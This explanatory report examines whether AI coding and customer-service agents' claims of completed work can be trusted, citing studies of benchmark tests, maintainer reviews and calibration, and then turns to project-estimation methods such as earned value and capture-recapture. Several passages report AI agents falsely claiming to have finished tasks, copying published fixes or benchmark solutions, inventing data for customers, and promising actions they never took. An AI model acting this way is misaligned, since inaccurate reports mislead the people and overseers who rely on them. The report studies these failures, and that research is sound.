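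Greenblatt suspects that habits and motivated reasoning drive most of this behaviour, and he hadn't seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way. But he would call a human colleague who behaved like this "pathologically dishonest". He also required agents to state that they had thoroughly completed the task before they could stop. They sometimes did so when it was plainly untrue, which he describes as effectively lying.

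Smyth and colleagues avoid the dispute by defining an overclaim without reference to intent. This is the better default because a trajectory usually shows what an agent did but not why. It is reasonable to call an overclaim a lie when the agent's reasoning records both the truth and a decision to report something else. The agent that thought it had repaired the database wasn't lying. Rewarding honesty wouldn't have corrected its report, because it had no reason to think the report was false.

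## Does passing the tests mean that the work is finished?

An agent can truthfully report that all the tests pass and still submit work that the project's owners would reject. Tests can also fail work that is sound. Most published success rates for programming agents are the share of tasks whose tests pass, so any comparison between what agents claim and what they achieve is only as reliable as those tests.

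### Code that passed, reviewed by maintainers

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares test results with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project. Four maintainers of the open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patches were attempts at 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and nearly all the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

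The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the same projects had already accepted. METR told them that some patches were written by people, but not which ones. They approved only 68% of the human-written patches. Reviewers disagree about style and other matters of taste, and these maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks.

If maintainers turn down a third of code that was good enough the first time, they presumably turn down some good AI code too. METR therefore divided the AI acceptance rate by the human one:

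$$\text{adjusted acceptance} = \frac{\text{share of AI patches accepted}}{0.68}.$$

If maintainers would accept a model's patches on 34% of tasks, the model's adjusted score is 50%. The test score needs no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests. METR published the gap between the two scores with and without the adjustment, and the other figures in the table are derived from those gaps.

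| Average of the five models | Unadjusted | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks where the patch passed the tests | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| Tasks where maintainers would accept the patch | 22.7% | 33.4% |
| Gap | 34.9 points | 24.2 points |

Even after the adjustment, maintainers would turn down about four in ten of the patches that passed. METR rounds this to "roughly half".

The 68% is uncertain because it comes from 47 patches, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The true rate could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, or guessed from the style of other patches that an AI wrote them. That could have made the human patches look better than they would in a fully blind review, but it is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

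METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 such patches for 27 tasks. They found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one task.

Maintainers had three main reasons for rejecting patches that passed the tests. Some patches didn't fix the problem, some fixed it but broke other code, and some worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Rejections for the first two reasons show that the tests were faulty, because those patches should have failed. Rejections for style don't, because tests aren't meant to catch it. Claude Opus 4 passed the maintainers' review barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were only about code quality. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on code quality than the Claude models.

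The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. An agent could probably have fixed many of the style problems in a few minutes if somebody had pointed them out. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents couldn't write acceptable code. The study measures how often a first attempt is ready to use, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to accept the code without reading it.

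The adjusted gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so the larger gap there may simply reflect a stricter reviewer. METR asked all four maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the review more lenient than a real one.

Estimates of how long a task an agent can manage depend heavily on how success is judged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% chance of passing the tests on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes, but when maintainers judged the work, that fell to tasks of about eight minutes. METR considers both estimates unstable because few of the tasks were long, but it is confident that the tests give a much higher estimate. This makes it a little less surprising that AI slowed developers down in METR's earlier trial, even though models were already passing about half of such tests.

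Newer models have the same trouble with standards that go beyond working code. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 60 tasks written by senior engineers. Each task has a hidden list of criteria, and to pass, an attempt must meet every criterion in the two highest grades of severity. More than half of those criteria concern something other than whether the code works, such as whether the agent reported truthfully on what it had checked. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra passed 31 to 34% of the time, and no other model passed more than 18.9% of the time. But the engineers built each task around a place where a leading model had failed, so these models would probably do better on ordinary work.

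### Security patches that only stop the crash

Researchers often grade a patch for a security bug by running one input that used to crash the program. If the program no longer crashes, the patch passes. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) took 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects and compared this method with tests that the projects' own developers had written for the real fixes.

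One of their examples is a bug in PHP, a programming language. PHP's range() function, which lists the values between two endpoints, crashed if one endpoint was a number and the other an empty list. An obvious patch is to report an error whenever either endpoint isn't text. This stops the crash and passes all of PHP's earlier tests, but it also rejects a number paired with a numeral stored as text, such as 9.9 and '0', which PHP is supposed to accept. The developers' new test includes this case.

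| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the developers' tests | Stopped the crash but failed those tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% | 33.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% | 29.5% |

Opus 4.7 stopped the crash in 101 cases, but 33 of those patches failed the developers' tests. Grading by the crash alone would make the problem look nearly solved. The projects' older tests did little to expose the bad patches, since Opus 4.7 passed them in 94.6% of cases. Le and colleagues think a patch that stops the crash but breaks a feature is worse than no patch, because people stop looking for the bug.

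*PatchBench* (2026) describes the same concern about SEC-bench, a set of 300 security repairs. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of them, but some of its patches may only suppress the crash. The model may also have memorized the published fixes, since the bugs are public.

Agents can also look the answer up. In one of Le and colleagues' case studies, an agent with web access fetched the developers' own fix within its first four tool calls after reading the bug description. Its patch passed both the crash test and the developers' test. Stricter tests can't detect this, because a copied fix works. But it doesn't show how the agent would handle a bug that nobody has fixed yet, so the researchers turned off web search for their main experiments.

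The developers' tests may sometimes be too strict. Le and colleagues confirmed that the original fix passes each test, but another sound fix could still fail if a test depends on a design decision missing from the bug description. Some of Opus 4.7's 33 patches might therefore have been acceptable, though the PHP example shows that others of this kind would cause real trouble.

Grading can also go wrong for more trivial reasons. In one case, an agent correctly fixed a bug in Fiber, a web framework, and improved the existing test for it. The developers had changed the same test file, so the grading program couldn't add their version and recorded a failure. Clashes like this affected up to about 32% of cases in one full run. Le and colleagues now restore the original test files before grading.

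### Criteria met and tasks completed

A grader can also divide a task into criteria and report what share of them the work meets. According to Arab48's *رغم تقدمها* (2026), a news report in Arabic, researchers at Alibaba and several Asian universities did this for 273 programming tasks with 2,331 hidden acceptance criteria. They based the tasks on real sessions in which people had struggled with AI tools and, for example, had to rephrase a request several times or undo the agent's changes, so the tasks are probably harder than typical requests.

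GPT-6 Astra did best of the ten models. It met 69.9% of the criteria on average but completed only 26.4% of the tasks. The gap looks large, but a much larger one would be expected if each criterion were a separate gamble. With about 8.5 criteria per task, the chance of meeting them all would be

$$0.699^{8.5} \approx 0.05.$$

Astra completed more than five times as many tasks as that, so its failures must have been concentrated in some tasks, with none in others. If 26.4% of tasks scored 100% and the overall average was 69.9%, the unfinished tasks averaged 59%.

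| Model | Criteria met, on average | Tasks completed | Completed if failures were independent | Criteria met on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.9% | 26.4% | 5% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.1% | 18.3% | 3% | 59% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.9% | 15.8% | 2% | 56% |
| Grok 4.6 | 51.1% | 6.6% | 0.3% | 48% |

Failures could cluster because some tasks are much harder than others, or because one mistake causes several criteria to fail. If an agent forgets to save a form, for example, every criterion that depends on the saved data will fail. Part of the effect may also come from using an average number of criteria per task. If half the tasks had four criteria and half had 13, independent failures would leave about 12% of tasks complete instead of 5%, which is still less than half of what Astra achieved.

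A batch of work with an average score of 70% may include some finished tasks and others that are less than 70% done. In this benchmark, Astra finished about a quarter of its tasks, and the rest were less complete than you would expect from its average score. Astra and Opus 5 did equally well on the tasks they left unfinished, so Astra's higher average comes almost entirely from finishing more tasks.

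The type of task also mattered. Arab48 reports that Astra completed 41% of the tasks that asked for a local change based on material such as an image or a recording, but only 17.9% of those that required coordinated changes across a whole codebase.

Unfinished work is sometimes nearly complete. In *BlenderWorld* (2026), agents had to create 3D scenes from real-world references. Astra met every criterion on 94 of 223 tasks and missed exactly one on another 64, about half of the tasks it didn't fully pass. The results were similar in *GameASG-Bench* (2026), a test of building computer games. Astra passed between 92 and 99% of each type of check, but passed every check on only 26 of 47 games.

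Work that fails only one check may need a little more work or a lot. For example, a game whose start button is the wrong colour and a game that won't start could each fail a single check. To judge how much is left, the recipient needs to know which checks failed and how the failures are spread across the tasks, and an average score doesn't show either.

Partial scores can also rank models differently than the number of completed tasks does. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash met 86.5% of the final requirements on average and Astra met 82.2%, but Astra completed 44 of the 61 tasks and DeepSeek completed 43. A difference of one task could easily be luck, so the two were about equal at finishing the work, even though DeepSeek had a clear lead on the partial score.

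### Tests that reject good work

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro. The company later audited SWE-bench Pro and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken.

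The audit began with an automatic filter that used the instructions, the tests and earlier attempts by models to flag 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, classifying 200 (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed every flagged task and classified 249 (34.1%) as broken. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter didn't flag, so more tasks may be broken.

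OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds. Some tests require details that aren't in the instructions, such as a particular way of writing the solution. Some instructions leave out a requirement that a programmer couldn't reasonably guess, and some point towards the wrong behaviour. Any of these three faults can make a competent programmer fail. The fourth kind is a test that checks too little and passes incomplete work. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. That leaves roughly a quarter of all tasks with one of the other three faults, which could cause good work to be rejected.

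OpenAI has an interest in blaming the tasks for its own models' failures on this test. But an independent audit posted on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, found a similar problem. It reports that 15 to 24% of the tasks can't be solved, in some cases because the tests pass only if the code uses the same class names that the original programmer chose.

The best models had nevertheless reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If 24% of tasks were unsolvable, no model could legitimately score above 76%. Either the real share is nearer 15%, or models passed some tasks without working out the answer. There is evidence for the second explanation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

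These faults affect the evidence on whether agents can predict their own success, because Kaddour and colleagues took their 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Suppose 25 of the 100 tasks had a fault that could reject good work and, in the worst case, all 25 rejected a sound patch by every model. The real success rates would then be 60% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 47% for Gemini 3 Pro and 52% for Claude Opus 4.5. Their overconfidence after reading the patches would fall from 38 to 13 points, from 55 to 30 and from 34 to 9, respectively.

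The true correction must be smaller, because the agents surely got some of those 25 tasks wrong and weak tests on other tasks would have passed some bad patches. So the agents were still overconfident, but probably by less than the published figures. Faulty tests could also have hidden some of the agents' ability to tell good patches from bad ones. For example, an agent that gave a sound patch a 90% chance of being correct would have looked wrong if a faulty test rejected it.

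### Successes reached by improper means

A test of the final result can miss harm done along the way. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, re-examined runs on tau-bench, a set of airline and shop customer-service tasks. Like the customer-service tasks Advani used, tau-bench judges success mainly by the final state of the database. Suppose a customer asks for a refund that the rules don't allow. If the agent promises the refund but never issues it, the database is correct, but the customer expects money that won't come.

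Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 judge each run on six further conditions. The agent had to follow the company's rules, describe them correctly, report data accurately, do what it claimed to do, respect the customer's wishes and answer the customer's questions. A successful run that violated any of these conditions counted as "corrupt".

| Agent and setting | Successes by the benchmark | Successes that met all six conditions | Share of successes that were corrupt |
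|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On the shop tasks, Mistral scored higher than Kimi by the benchmark's count but lower once the six conditions were applied. Mistral often invented prices and flight details. GPT-5's most common fault in the airline tasks was breaking the company's rules, and it sometimes agreed to do something but never did it.

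The researchers read all 131 airline runs that the judge had marked as corrupt and confirmed about 94 to 95% of them, so the judge raised few false alarms. This check doesn't show how many violations the judge missed, and GPT-5 may have been lenient when judging its own runs.

The six conditions also treat every violation alike, whether an agent describes a baggage rule slightly inaccurately or cancels a booking without permission. A company might tolerate the first violation but would want to rule out the second, so the corrupt share is an upper limit on the share of successes it would reject, at least among the violations that the judge caught.

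Flaws in the benchmark caused some of the corrupt successes. The simulated customer, played by GPT-4.1, occasionally confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to carry out the action. Some of these runs still counted as successes.

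## Which checks improve progress estimates in human projects?

To depend less on programmers' opinions of their own progress, a manager can count only the work that someone else has accepted, look up how similar projects turned out, or have two reviewers search for defects separately and compare their lists. These checks can help even if the programmers judge their own progress poorly, though they all still involve some judgement.

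### Counting only accepted work

Earned value is the budgeted cost of the work done so far. If the plan allows £10,000 for a piece of work (a "package"), finishing it earns £10,000, whatever it actually cost. Dividing earned value by actual cost gives the cost performance index, or CPI:

$$\text{CPI} = \frac{\text{earned value}}{\text{actual cost}}, \qquad \text{forecast of final cost} = \frac{\text{total budget}}{\text{CPI}}.$$

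An index of 0.8 means that each pound spent has bought 80 pence of planned work. The forecast assumes that the rest of the project will go at the same rate.

Suppose a project has ten packages with a budget of 10 each. The client has accepted four, the programmers say that four more are 90% done, and nobody has started the last two. The project has cost 80 so far.

| Credit for an unfinished package | Earned value | CPI | Forecast of final cost |
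|---|---|---|---|
| The programmers' own percentage | 76 | 0.95 | 105 |
| Nothing until the client accepts it | 40 | 0.50 | 200 |

The forecast of 105 is too low if the four open packages are less complete than the programmers think. The forecast of 200 is too high even if everyone is honest, because it counts the money spent on those packages but none of the work done on them. If the packages are 60% done, the earned value is 64 and the forecast should be 125.

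Smaller packages bring the two forecasts closer together. Suppose the manager had divided the same project into 100 packages worth 1 each, with each of the four programmers working on one at a time. With the same real progress, the client would have accepted 62 packages, and the four open ones would be half done. If the programmers again claimed 90% for those four, the forecast would be 122. With no credit for them, it would be 129. The gap is smaller because the programmers can now exaggerate progress on only about 4% of the budget, compared with 40% before.

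*Measuring progress in software development* (Kiewel, 1998) describes a team that used work packages of 40 to 100 hours, each with a written completion condition. Much smaller packages would take more time to administer, since someone has to check each one. If programmers approve their own packages, counting only completed packages still relies on their opinion, as an estimate of "90% complete" does.

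Neither way of counting covers work that isn't on the list. The team whose task list kept growing counted only finished tasks and still reported 90% for six weeks. Packages that the client accepts separately may also fail to work together, and the plan has no budget for the repairs.

The usual earned value schedule index also becomes a poor measure of lateness near the end of a project. It divides the value earned by the value planned for that date. When a late project finishes, both figures equal the total budget, so the index is 1 however late the project is. *Stability Properties in Department of Defense Contracts* (Petter, Ritschel and White, 2015) cites research that found the index was no longer useful after a contract was about 67% complete.

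An alternative, earned schedule, compares the time planned for reaching a point in the project with the time it actually took. If a project has taken 12 months to reach the point planned for month 8, its index is 8/12, or 0.67. At the same pace, a project planned for 10 months would take 15.

### Does the cost index settle early?

A forecast made from the index is most useful early in a project, when there is still time to change course. Many project managers have learned the rule that the index hardly changes once a contract is 20% complete. The rule goes back to Christensen and Heise's *Cost Performance Index Stability*, which studied 155 US defence contracts. In 134 of them (86%), the index's highest and lowest values from the 20% point onwards were less than 0.2 apart.

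That is a loose standard for a forecast. Suppose a contract with a budget of 100 has an index of 0.9 for the first fifth of the work and 0.7 for the rest. At the 20% point the forecast is 111, but the final cost is about 137. The index for the whole contract has fallen only from 0.90 to 0.73, so the contract counts as stable.

Christensen and Heise point out that the index changes slowly largely because it is cumulative. Each month's results are added to a growing total, so each new month affects the index less. When they calculated the index separately for each three-month period, it was stable for only 6% of contracts, even in the second half of the work. A steady cumulative index is therefore weak evidence that the contractor is still working as efficiently as before.

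Petter and colleagues applied three definitions of stability to 209 later contracts.

| Definition of "stable" | Contracts stable from 20% complete | When at least 80% of contracts were stable |
|---|---|---|
| Highest and lowest later values within 0.2 of each other | 83% | 20% complete |
| Final value within 0.10 of the value at that point | 56% | 55% complete |
| Final value within 10% of the value at that point | 55% | 60% complete |

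The rule holds under the definition that Christensen and Heise used, but not under stricter ones. A manager who needs to know how close the final index will be to the current one should use a stricter definition, which means waiting until more than half the work is done.

Even these results may be too favorable, because Petter and colleagues left out contracts whose managers had reset the budget above the original target, about a fifth of those in their database. These were presumably among the most troubled contracts, and nobody can tell at the 20% point which contracts will have their budgets reset.

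The rule does worse outside large defence contracts. According to Petter and colleagues, Henderson and Zwikael's *Does project performance stability exist?* examined 45 computing and construction projects in Britain, Israel and Australia, and found that the index often settled only after 80% of the work was complete. Forecasts of final cost also seem to become accurate late. *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #108* cites studies in which they came within 10% of the final cost when the work was about 50%, 55% or 70% complete.

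A cost forecast based on an early index is still useful as a lower limit, because the index usually falls as work continues. In Christensen and Heise's data, it trended downwards in 126 contracts and upwards in 29. The Navy's A-12 bomber had an index of only 0.76 at 48% complete, which implies a final cost about 32% over budget. To avoid an overrun, the contractors would have needed an index of 1.22 on the remaining work. The required figure may have been even higher, since the formula Christensen and Heise give yields 1.41. The official in charge of the program treated the cost forecast as a maximum, although it was closer to a minimum.

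### Comparison with similar past projects

Earned value can't help before work starts, since there is nothing to count. A manager can then use reference class forecasting, which corrects an estimate by looking at how far similar projects missed theirs. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), on a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, describes the steps:

1. Find a group of similar finished projects. The report suggests at least 20 to 30.
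2. Work out how far each one exceeded its estimate.
3. Raise the new estimate accordingly, with a further adjustment if the new project seems more or less risky than the group.

Suppose a firm has 20 completed projects suitable for comparison. Ten overran by 30% or less, and 18 by 90% or less. A manager with a 12-month plan could promise delivery in 15.6 months with about an even chance of being on time, or in 22.8 months with a 90% chance. The method corrects the usual optimism of the single estimate and replaces a range that is probably too narrow.

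*Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) calculates that investors in a railway first estimated at £4 billion should add £1.6 billion if they accept a 50% risk of an overrun, or £2.7 billion if they accept only a 10% risk. *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* reports that planners have traditionally added a fixed allowance, often 10%. For this railway, 10% would be £400 million.

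The method is meant to counter the planning fallacy, which affects experts too. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes a team developing a curriculum. One member, an expert on such projects, made the same kind of optimistic forecast as everyone else until somebody asked him how comparable teams had done.

#### How accurate is it?

*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared reference class forecasting with earned value and Monte Carlo simulation, which simulates many possible versions of a project to see how its cost and length vary. On data from real projects, reference class forecasting was the most accurate of the three for both cost and time.

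*Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, a further study of 52 real projects by Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam, reported preliminary average improvements of 4.3 percentage points for time and 2.6 for cost. These gains are modest. The two studies are also not fully independent, because Vanhoucke worked on both.

Correcting too much can also make forecasts worse. When Servranckx and colleagues adjusted the correction for the spread of past errors, the forecasts were worse than the managers' originals by 6.4 points for time and 4.1 for cost. They suggest that the larger corrections made the forecasts too pessimistic. A client who asks for a 90% chance of staying within budget should expect the budget to exceed the actual cost about 90% of the time.

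The UK government has built the method into its guidance for transport projects (*Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, 2018). In the United States, the American Planning Association recommended it, but *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) says that it hasn't caught on. Official adoption doesn't show that the method works, and *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches?*, a case study of an Australian road authority, found little evidence on how this method's accuracy compares with that of other methods.

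#### Which projects are similar?

A city planning a tram line could compare it with all transport projects, all railways or only tram lines through old city centres. The broadest group has plenty of projects, but most are unlike the tram. The narrowest may have only five, so one disaster would greatly change the estimate. A manager who wants a low estimate can also choose the group that gives one.

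Servranckx and colleagues asked 76 project managers which properties make projects similar, then tested the six best. Using more properties generally improved time forecasts. The average improvement rose from 2.2 points with one property to 6.9 with five, then fell to 6.6 with six. But the study had only 52 projects, and five properties could split them into up to 32 groups even if each property had only two possible values. Many groups must have been far smaller than the recommended 20 to 30 projects, so the best number of properties could easily be different in another set of projects.

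A new kind of project may have no good comparison among past ones. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* accepts that forecasting by comparison can miss outcomes more extreme than any on record, but argues that it is still more accurate for most projects. This seems right, provided someone looks separately for dangers the past projects didn't face.

People can also work around the correction. If a department adds 40% to every estimate, promoters have a reason to submit lower ones, and contractors who know about the extra money have less reason to keep costs down. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, a study of how one public budget took shape, argues that trying to remove bias is futile because people need it to make a project seem relevant. A single case can show how people distort the method to suit their purposes, but not whether uncorrected estimates would have been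 better on average.

### Smaller tasks and feedback on past estimates

Managers often break a job into parts and add up the estimates. This helps if the errors are random. Suppose a job has 16 tasks that should take ten hours each, and each estimate is typically off by five hours in either direction. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the total is

$$5 \times \sqrt{16} = 20 \text{ hours},$$

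or 12.5% of the job, compared with 50% for a single task. But if the programmer underestimates every task by a fifth, she also underestimates the total by a fifth. Any task she forgets makes the total still lower.

Breaking a judgement into parts can also overcorrect for optimism. Panko's students were too optimistic about whole spreadsheets, but their combined estimates for single cells were too pessimistic.

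Experiments with feedback have also had mixed results. Buehler and colleagues' students no longer underestimated, on average, how long their work would take when they drew on past experience, but Panko's warning had no clear effect on spreadsheet errors. This may be because someone who learns that her essays take twice as long as planned can double her next estimate, whereas someone who learns that most spreadsheets contain errors still has to find the errors in hers.

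Kiewel's team combined smaller tasks with feedback. Developers recorded their hours each week, estimated the hours remaining and added any task they had forgotten, so that the next project's estimates could include it. The team calculated progress as

$$\text{percent complete} = \frac{\text{hours spent}}{\text{hours spent} + \text{estimated hours remaining}}.$$

If a developer has spent 45 hours on a package budgeted at 50 and thinks she needs another 25, the package is 64% complete (45 of 70 hours). Dividing the hours spent by the original budget would give 90%. The manager also looked closely at any package whose expected total was rising.

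Calculating progress from hours spent and hours remaining only works if the weekly estimates of remaining hours are honest and reasonably good. A developer who always says "five more hours" will report 90% after 45 hours and 95% after 95. Kiewel says that the team noticed problems earlier and could send help sooner, but he was describing his own project and had no similar team to compare it with.

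His executives liked the reports at first. After several packages showed that the executives' release dates were unrealistic, they stopped asking for the packages and told the developers to start work.

### Estimating the defects nobody has found

A team can finish every work package and still not know how many defects remain. If two people review the work separately, the overlap between the defects they find can be used to estimate how many remain. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many in the next catch are marked.

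Suppose one reviewer finds 20 defects and another finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the defects that the first one found. If he is equally good at finding the defects she missed, his 15 are also half of the total, so there are 30. Together they found 25 different defects, which leaves 5. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ for the number each finds and $m$ for the number in common,

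$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30.$$

With lists this short, chance can change the estimate a lot. If the reviewers had found 12 of the same defects instead of 10, the estimate would be 2 unfound defects, and with 8 in common it would be between 10 and 11.

#### When the reviews aren't independent

The formula requires that a defect found by one reviewer is no more likely than any other defect to be found by the second reviewer. The reviewers can differ in skill, but they must not share their findings, and the defects should be about equally hard to find.

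Two reviewers can estimate the total number of defects in a document by checking it independently, multiplying the numbers they each find, and dividing by the number they both find. This formula assumes that all defects are equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Suppose a document has 40 defects, and each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding any of the 20 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding any of the 20 hard ones. On average, each reviewer finds 18 defects, including 13 that both find. The formula then gives a total of about 25. Together they have found 23, so the estimate implies that about two remain, when there are actually 17.

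The estimate is too low when something leads reviewers to the same defects, such as shared training or talking to each other about the work. Dividing the work between them makes it too high. If one concentrates on calculations and the other on screen layouts, they might find 12 defects each, with only two in common. The formula then gives a total of 72, even if there are only 30. If they have none in common, it gives no estimate.

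#### Tests on real documents

Capture-recapture methods usually seem to underestimate the number of defects in a document. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues tested several versions using reviews by software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The professionals reviewed software requirements documents whose defects the researchers already knew. All the versions tended to give totals that were too low, and none was accurate enough with fewer than four reviewers. With four or five, the versions that allow some defects to be harder to find than others had typical errors of 5 to 16%.

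For some of these documents, the "known" defects were those people found later in development. If people missed others, the estimates were even further below the true number.

Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam concluded in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that sorting the defects and applying a correction factor from past reviews improved the estimate of the total number of defects. But a correction that suits one set of documents may not suit another. *Evaluation of capture recapture models*, which used requirements written for a student course, found that estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two.

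An inaccurate estimate of total defects can still lead to the right decision. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, give the example of a company that wants reviewers to find at least 57% of a document's defects. The reviewers find 20 of the 30 defects, or 67%, but the capture-recapture method estimates a total of only 24, which would mean they had found 83%. Both figures exceed 57%, so the company correctly lets the document through.

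In their simulations of two-person reviews, a version of the formula adjusted for small numbers led to better decisions than never repeating a review. For the example with 20 and 15 defects, this version gives

$$\hat{N} = \frac{(20+1)(15+1)}{10+1} - 1 \approx 29.5.$$

The adjustment doesn't solve the problem of defects that are hard to find. If the company in the 40-defect example required reviewers to find 70% of the defects, it would accept the document, because the basic formula would give an estimate of 92% when the reviewers had found only 58%. A high estimate of remaining defects from two reviewers is a useful warning, but a low one is not a good reason to stop reviewing.

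The method also misses defects that nobody can reach yet. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) compares a bug to a closed door with other bugs in the room behind it. If a program crashes at login, neither tester will find the faults on the next screen. The paper also argues that the decision to release software should depend on which defects users will encounter rather than how many are left. For example, ten defects in a feature that nobody uses may matter less than one on the payment page.

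*PROBE* (2026) gives a similar reason for caution about known bugs. It compared the bugs that AI coding agents find with those that software maintainers fix, and the two groups found different ones. Maintainers fixed 2,445 bugs, so at least that many were present at the start, but the data give no upper limit.

### What outside review adds, and what it costs

The best evidence on the value of review concerns documents and code. According to a literature review that El-Emam and Laitenberger cite, inspections find 57% of defects on average. If two people spend ten hours each inspecting a document with 30 defects, they should find about 17. The inspection saves time overall if repairing those defects later would have taken at least 1.2 hours longer per defect. A second inspection would start with the remaining 13 defects, which are probably harder to find. Even if it also found 57% in 20 hours,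 it would have to save 2.7 hours per defect found.

Adding more reviewers soon helps very little. El-Emam and Laitenberger describe an experiment in which two inspectors found significantly more defects than one, but four found only slightly more than two did. If each inspector had an independent 50% chance of finding each defect, two would find 75% of the defects and four would find 94%. The small difference suggests that the extra inspectors mostly found the same defects as the others. Such overlap is also why capture-recapture estimates tend to be too low.

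Companies often skip a second inspection even when they have reason to do one. In a survey at Hewlett-Packard, more than half of respondents had never reinspected anything. AT&T did not reinspect some modules even though its own data indicated that they needed it.

The benefit of outside review of a whole project is harder to estimate because it depends on what people do with the findings. Reviewers at GAO and the World Bank disagree with official ratings, but their reviews take staff time and save nothing unless a better rating changes a decision.

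The A-12 bomber program had outside review. Government analysts estimated that the final cost would be as much as $1 billion above the contractors' figure, and routine analysis showed that cost and schedule were getting worse. But nobody made the significance of this clear to senior civilian officials. The Navy's inquiry found that both the contractors and the government's own program manager had supported unrealistic estimates. The Defense Department cancelled the program in January 1991, when it was on course to exceed the contract price by $1 billion and was at least a year late.

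Afterwards, the department required program offices to justify any forecast lower than the one implied by the cost index. The check is easy because anyone with the contractor's monthly report can calculate the implied forecast by division. Its value depends on whether the reviewer is willing to reject the justification.

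## Which checks catch false completion claims by AI agents?

An AI agent leaves a full record of its work, which human builders rarely do. The person who receives the work can ask another model to review it, compare the agent's report with the record, or try out the result without relying on either. The less a check relies on the agent's own account, the less a confident report can distort its result.

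### Asking for bugs instead of confirmation

A developer can start by asking a reviewing model to look for problems before it estimates a patch's chance of success. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, agents that had read a finished patch overestimated that chance by 34 to 55 percentage points. The researchers then told the reviewing agent to look for problems before giving a probability. It still ran on the same model as the agent that wrote the patch.

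One patch that failed was meant to add a missing identifier to search results in OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that a later function would drop the new identifier before the user saw it, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

| Model | Calibration error, ordinary review | Calibration error, bug-finding | Fall in confidence on good patches | Fall in confidence on bad patches |
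|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.42 | 0.30 | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.66 | 0.53 | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 8 points | 16 points |

The calibration error improved for all three models, but that doesn't prove that they found more bugs. Most of the patches were bad, so subtracting ten points from every estimate would also have reduced the error. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far confidence fell on good and bad patches. GPT's confidence fell by almost the same amount on both, so the new prompt lowered its estimates without helping it tell good patches from bad ones. Gemini's and Claude's confidence fell further on the bad patches. Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57 and Claude's from 0.55 to 0.64, but with only 100 tasks, either difference could be due to chance (p = 0.18 and 0.09).

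If a model is equally overconfident about everything, a developer can correct its estimates with arithmetic. Platt scaling converts each estimate $s$ into

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as+b)}},$$

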